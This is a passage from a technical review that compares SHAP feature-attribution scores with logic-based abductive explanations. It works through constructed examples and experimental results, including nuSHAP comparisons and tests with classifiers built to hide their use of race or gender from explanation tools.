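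The I5 example is stronger evidence. With the baseline (0,0,0,0), which meets both conditions, the irrelevant feature scores 1/4 and each relevant feature scores −1/12, a wider gap than with uniform inputs. With the baseline (0,0,0,1), all four features score zero, although three are relevant.

### Impossible and rare inputs

AXps depend on a choice of inputs too, because their guarantee also covers combinations of feature values that never occur. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) notes that logic-based explanations often assume that all inputs are equally likely and possible. A defender of SHAP can fairly object that one absurd input, such as a pregnant man, may then determine whether a feature is relevant.

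One reply is to add constraints that exclude impossible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that this can make relevant features irrelevant and irrelevant features relevant. Their examples have two yes/no features, and the input (1,0) is impossible, so x2 = 0 implies x1 = 0.

- For x1 OR x2 at (0,0), the only AXp without the constraint is {1,2}. With it, x2 = 0 is enough to guarantee the output 0, so {2} is the only AXp and feature 1 becomes irrelevant.
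- For NOT x1 at (0,0), the only AXp without the constraint is {1}. With it, {2} is also an AXp, so feature 2 becomes relevant although the classifier never uses it.

The second result resembles a known difference between versions of SHAP. If the three possible inputs are equally likely, the conditional version gives both features a score of 1/6, because learning that x2 = 0 reveals x1. The marginal version gives 1/3 and 0, but only by including the impossible input (1,0) in its average. Both approaches thus require the same choice between counting inputs that cannot occur and crediting features that the model ignores.

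Cooper and Amgoud avoid this problem for AXps by comparing the sets of possible inputs that explanations cover and discarding any explanation that covers only part of what another covers. In the second example, x1 = 0 covers two possible inputs and x2 = 0 covers only one of them, so {2} is discarded and feature 2 is irrelevant again.

Comparing coverage can greatly shorten the list of explanations. Suppose a classifier with 21 features outputs x21, and in every allowed input x21 is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other features are 1. When all the features are 1, any ten of the first twenty guarantee the prediction, which gives 184,756 AXps besides {21}. Comparing their coverage leaves only {21}. The drawback is higher computational complexity. Checking a candidate explanation is co-NP-complete for ordinary guarantees, but checking that no other explanation covers more is Π2p-complete,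 one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

Constraints rule out impossible inputs, but rare ones remain. Probabilistic explanations handle these by accepting a set of features if fixing their values makes the prediction likely enough. In the earlier classifier with 22 features, a threshold of 99% leaves {1} as the only minimal set. The twenty features that were relevant only because of a single rare combination become irrelevant, and the SHAP ranking no longer places an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

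A threshold can also make an irrelevant feature relevant. For x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (0,0,1), {1} is the only AXp, so feature 2 is irrelevant. With nothing fixed, the predicted 0 has a probability of 5/8, and fixing x2 = 0 raises it to 3/4. At a threshold of 70%, {2} is therefore sufficient by itself.

In the I5 example, however, SHAP still misranks features when relevance is defined by probabilistic explanations. Under uniform inputs, the prediction has a probability of 13/16 when no features are fixed. At any threshold up to 13/16, the empty set is enough and no feature is relevant. At higher thresholds, only sets containing features 1, 2 and 3 qualify. Feature 4 is irrelevant at every threshold.

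The remaining reply is to check guarantees only against recorded inputs, as nuSHAP does. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this treats every unrecorded input as impossible. For example, they explain the function (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) at (1,1,1,1) using a sample of six inputs. The AXps in the full input space are {1,2} and {3,4}. In the sample, x1 = 1 never occurs with x2 = 0, so {1} replaces {1,2} and feature 2 becomes irrelevant.

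Explanations from a sample can also contradict each other. In the same six inputs, the output is always 1 when x1 = 1 and always 0 when x4 = 0, so each condition counts as a sufficient reason for its output. The input (1,1,0,0), which is not in the sample, meets both conditions, so the two explanations imply different outputs for it. Cooper and Amgoud prove that AXps computed over all possible inputs never conflict in this way.

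## What comparisons on trained models show

Researchers wrote most of the classifiers discussed so far by hand, which leaves open how often trained models have the same problems. Experiments on trained models address two issues, which the papers sometimes conflate. One is estimation error, the gap between the SHAP tool's output and the exact SHAP scores. The other is whether the exact scores follow relevance. Several experiments compare the tool's output directly with a logic-based score, so a mismatch could come from estimation error or from the exact scores themselves.

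### Estimation error

Huang and Marques-Silva measured estimation error in the 2023 test mentioned earlier, in which the SHAP tool ordered every pair of features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 instances. They used six benchmark datasets generated from logical rules, such as parity, each with six to ten yes/no features. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree that tests a feature at most once on any path, converted it to a d-DNNF circuit to compute the exact SHAP scores, and explained every possible input. They gave the SHAP tool a uniformly sampled dataset because the exact scores are based on uniformly distributed inputs.

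A wrong pair is two features that the tool's output puts in the opposite order from the exact scores. There were no wrong pairs in 113 instances (3.53% of the total), all of which came from two of the six datasets. In total, 29.41% of instances had at most four wrong pairs.

A perfect ordering is a demanding test, though, because ten features form 45 pairs and one wrong pair is enough to fail. The tool's order was often wrong but far from random. In the two datasets with ten features, about 96% of instances had at most 12 wrong pairs, whereas a random order would get about half the pairs wrong.

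The count also weights a swap between two nearly equal scores the same as a swap between the most and least important features. Sampling alone can reverse the order of nearly equal scores. For x1 AND x2 at (1,1), both features have an exact score of 3/8. If the tool averages over three sampled inputs, (0,1), (0,1) and (1,0), feature 1 scores 2/3 and feature 2 scores 1/3, even if the tool makes no other error. Huang and Marques-Silva don't say how they counted pairs with equal exact scores.

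It is hard to know how far their result applies to SHAP as people use it now, because they used the public distribution but give neither its version nor the estimation method they ran. With ten yes/no features there are only 1,024 coalitions and 1,024 inputs, so a computer can go through all of them and avoid estimation errors. The software's ExactExplainer mode goes through every coalition, and later experiments used it for their smaller datasets.

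### Exact scores in the same trees

The same paper compares the exact SHAP scores with relevance in the six trained trees. This comparison is the most direct evidence on the second issue because it involves no estimation. In the last column, "top" means the two largest scores for datasets with six features and the three largest for the others. An instance counts only if some relevant feature scores lower.

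| Dataset | Features | Instances | An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | An irrelevant feature is at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% | 0% |
| threeOf9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mofn_3_7_10 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0% |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% | 0% |

Overall, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 995 of the 3,200 instances (31%), and an irrelevant feature ranked first in about 13%. The exhaustive search over four-feature functions found such misrankings in at most 10% of instances, so they were more common in these trained trees.

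However, no relevant feature had a score of exactly zero in any of the six trees, so the cancellations behind the most striking counterexamples did not occur.

These percentages are hard to generalize. They range from 3% to 59% across six artificial datasets, and they give every possible input equal weight, whereas real inputs cluster.

It is also not obvious how much harm each misranking would do. Huang and Marques-Silva single out an xd6 instance, (0,0,0,1,0,1,0,0,0) with prediction 0, as one that would mislead a decision maker. The exact scores put feature 5 first, then features 6 and 4, which are irrelevant, and then the other six features, which are all relevant. A simple rule has the same irrelevant features at this input and gives the same order, apart from ties:

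κ = (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x5 AND x6) OR (x7 AND x8 AND x9).

The SHAP scores are −0.281 for feature 5, 0.076 each for features 4 and 6, and −0.034 for each of the others. The output is 0 because every bracket contains a 0. In the second bracket only x5 is 0, so each AXp consists of feature 5, one of features 1 to 3 and one of features 7 to 9. Features 1 to 3 are interchangeable, as are features 7 to 9, which keeps their scores small. Features 4 and 6 get larger scores because, with both equal to 1, changing x5 alone would make the second bracket true.

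The ranking would help someone who wanted to change this prediction, since changing x5 is enough and x5 ranks first. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know which values guarantee the prediction, because the features ranked second and third play no part in guaranteeing it.

### The SHAP tool and nuSHAP

The largest comparison uses nuSHAP, the tool that estimates corrected SHAP scores. In 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues compared it with the SHAP tool on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They explained 50 instances per tabular dataset and 20 for MNIST. For the SHAP tool, they used ExactExplainer on the four datasets with the fewest features and methods that sample coalitions or orderings on the rest. They recorded the inputs that the SHAP tool generated and used the same inputs to test sufficiency in nuSHAP.

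They compared the two rankings by rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the lists. Let A(d) be the share of features that the top d places of both lists have in common. With their settings, the measure is

A(1)/2 + A(2)/4 + A(3)/8 + A(4)/16 + A(5)/32.

Two lists score 0.47 if they differ only in the order of their first two features, and 0.69 if they share their first feature and nothing else in the top five. Identical lists score 0.97, because the five weights add up to 31/32, or 0.94 on iris, which has only four features. The measure therefore cannot reach 1 at these settings, though Marques-Silva and colleagues call it surprising that it never does. On corral, iris and mux6, at least one instance reached the highest possible value.

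The table gives the mean overlap for rankings of the SHAP tool's output by absolute value. For comparison, it gives the average overlap of two random orderings, which is about 1.78 divided by the number of features when there are at least five features.

| Dataset (features) | Model | Mean overlap | Random orderings | SHAP tool, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (14) | logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
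| corral (6) | logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris (4) | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 (6) | decision tree | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 (42) | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase (57) | nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf (44) | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 (166) | boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
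| coil2000 (85) | boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna (180) | boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST (784) | convolutional network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The overlap between the two sets of scores is well above chance on every tabular dataset and close to the maximum on iris, so Marques-Silva and colleagues' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between them is too strong. But on most of these datasets the overlap is low enough that a user who switched tools would often see different features at the top.

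Ties account for an unknown part of the difference. Rank-biased overlap compares strict orderings, so the experimenters had to break ties between features with equal scores, but they don't say how. If nuSHAP gives two features 1/2 each and the rest zero, the order of those two is arbitrary, yet it alone can change the overlap from 0.97 to 0.47. If only one feature has a nonzero score, the remaining places in nuSHAP's top five go to features tied at zero. The SHAP tool could then rank the only relevant feature first and still have an overlap of 0.69.

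The MNIST result is even weaker. The average pixel has a corrected score of 1/784, or about 0.0013, which is less than the permitted estimation error of 0.0015. Unless a few pixels have much larger scores than the rest, nuSHAP's own ranking of pixels is mostly noise, and one would expect an overlap near zero whatever the SHAP tool did.

Corral and mux6 give the cleanest comparisons. For these datasets, the SHAP tool generated almost all of the 64 possible inputs, so sufficiency on the recorded inputs nearly matches sufficiency in the model. ExactExplainer also avoids the error from sampling coalitions. The mean overlaps of 0.50 and 0.69 therefore mainly reflect the change of game, together with ties and the SHAP tool's use of training data for its averages. On the larger datasets, estimation error in both sets of scores and gaps in the recorded inputs could also affect the overlap.

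nuSHAP's running times are practical, and it was faster than the SHAP tool on six of the eleven datasets. But it started from inputs whose predictions the SHAP tool had already obtained, so the times may leave out part of the work. Létoffé and colleagues report the same overlaps and times in their April 2026 overview, so it is not a second test.

### Comparisons with other logic-based scores

Other experiments evaluate SHAP scores against scores based on AXps or CXps. In Yu and colleagues' income example, education belongs to both AXps and the person's family relationship is irrelevant, but the SHAP tool did not rank education first and gave family relationship a nonzero score. LIME, another tool that scores features by sampling inputs near the instance, did the same. Yu and colleagues also report that both tools' scores often differ from formal feature attribution on tabular data, image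 data and software defect prediction.

Huang and colleagues compared two logic-based scores, the Shapley version of AxFi and weighted formal feature attribution (WFFA), with each other and with the SHAP tool. The two logic-based scores often ranked features differently, although using one as the yardstick assumes that such scores broadly agree. The table gives the mean rank-biased overlap for each dataset, with the SHAP tool's output again ranked by absolute value.

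| Dataset | Model | WFFA and AxFi | WFFA and SHAP tool | AxFi and SHAP tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | classification tree | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS | classification tree | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Recidivism | classification tree | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Auto-MPG | regression tree | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Boston house prices | regression tree | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | boosted trees | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
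| Vehicle | boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Wine | boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Openstack | logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Qt | logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Neither WFFA nor AxFi is misleading by the critics' definition, yet their rankings on Wine have almost nothing in common. On Auto-MPG, Vehicle and Wine, the SHAP tool's ranking was closer to one of these two rankings than the two were to each other. Low overlap with a logic-based score is therefore not enough to show that the SHAP tool assigned importance to irrelevant features. Showing that requires counting the irrelevant features near the top of its ranking, as the 2023 test did.

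However, on Openstack and Qt, two datasets for predicting software defects, the two logic-based rankings mostly agree and the SHAP tool's ranking differs sharply from both. The choice of logic-based score is therefore not the main cause of the disagreement. The models are logistic regressions, in which a feature with a large weight can have a large SHAP score even when it is irrelevant. This may explain the disagreement, but Huang and colleagues do not test it.

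The scores can disagree less in individual cases than the averages suggest. For one person in the Recidivism data, WFFA, the Banzhaf version of AxFi and the SHAP tool all have the same top four features, though not all in the same order: age, prison violations, prior convictions and whether the crime was against property. The SHAP tool gives scores close to zero to being married and to whether the crime was against a person, although both features are relevant.

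Which tool is faster depends on the model. On the Adult tree, AxFi took 0.006 seconds per instance and the SHAP tool took 26 seconds, partly because Huang and colleagues had to use Kernel SHAP. SHAP's faster method for trees does not support the software they used to train their trees. On the boosted trees for Vehicle, the SHAP tool took 0.001 seconds and AxFi took more than eight minutes.

### Classifiers with a known answer

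A more convincing test would use models for which everyone agrees on the right answer. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* comes closest, with classifiers built to hide their use of race or gender. The design comes from earlier work by Slack and colleagues on deceiving explanation tools. A first model predicts whether an input looks like real data. If it does, the classifier uses only race. If not, it uses one or two made-up features unrelated to race. The SHAP tool and LIME query the classifier on many unrealistic inputs, so much of the output they analyze comes from its harmless part.

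The realistic inputs came from the COMPAS data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Race decided the outcome for nearly all the people in the test set, so a good explanation should usually rank race first. The table covers the version with two made-up features. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because tied features share a rank.

| Score | Race ranked first | First made-up feature ranked first |
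|---|---|---|
| SHAP tool | 41.6% | 25.2% |
| Responsibility index | 94.6% | 60.8% |
| Holler–Packel index | 86.7% | 14.6% |
| Deegan–Packel index | 86.7% | 14.6% |

The responsibility index scores best in the first column, but it ranked race and a made-up feature joint first in more than half of the cases. The other two indices separated the two features much better. On a German credit dataset, where the hidden feature was gender, all three indices ranked gender first in at least about 87% of cases, and the SHAP tool never did. In the version of the COMPAS test aimed at LIME, LIME never ranked race among its top three features.

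This result doesn't depend on accepting relevance as the standard, since a defender of SHAP would also want race to rank first when race alone determines the output. But the classifiers were designed to fool the SHAP tool and LIME specifically, so the percentages are weak evidence about models that weren't designed to deceive. The experiment also didn't include an attack on the AXp-based indices. Their guarantees cover unrealistic inputs too, so an attacker might hide race among many other features by adding rare exceptions that make those features relevant.

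None of these experiments measured whether people make better decisions with one set of scores than with another. They also didn't test recourse, which would mean changing the top-ranked features and checking whether the prediction changed. A recourse test would be easy to add, since the experimenters already had the models and could rerun them on altered inputs, but it would favour scores built around changing the prediction. Researchers who wanted to test the defence that SHAP is meant for a different question would have to give people a task that suits that question, such as judging which features put one applicant's estimated risk above the average.
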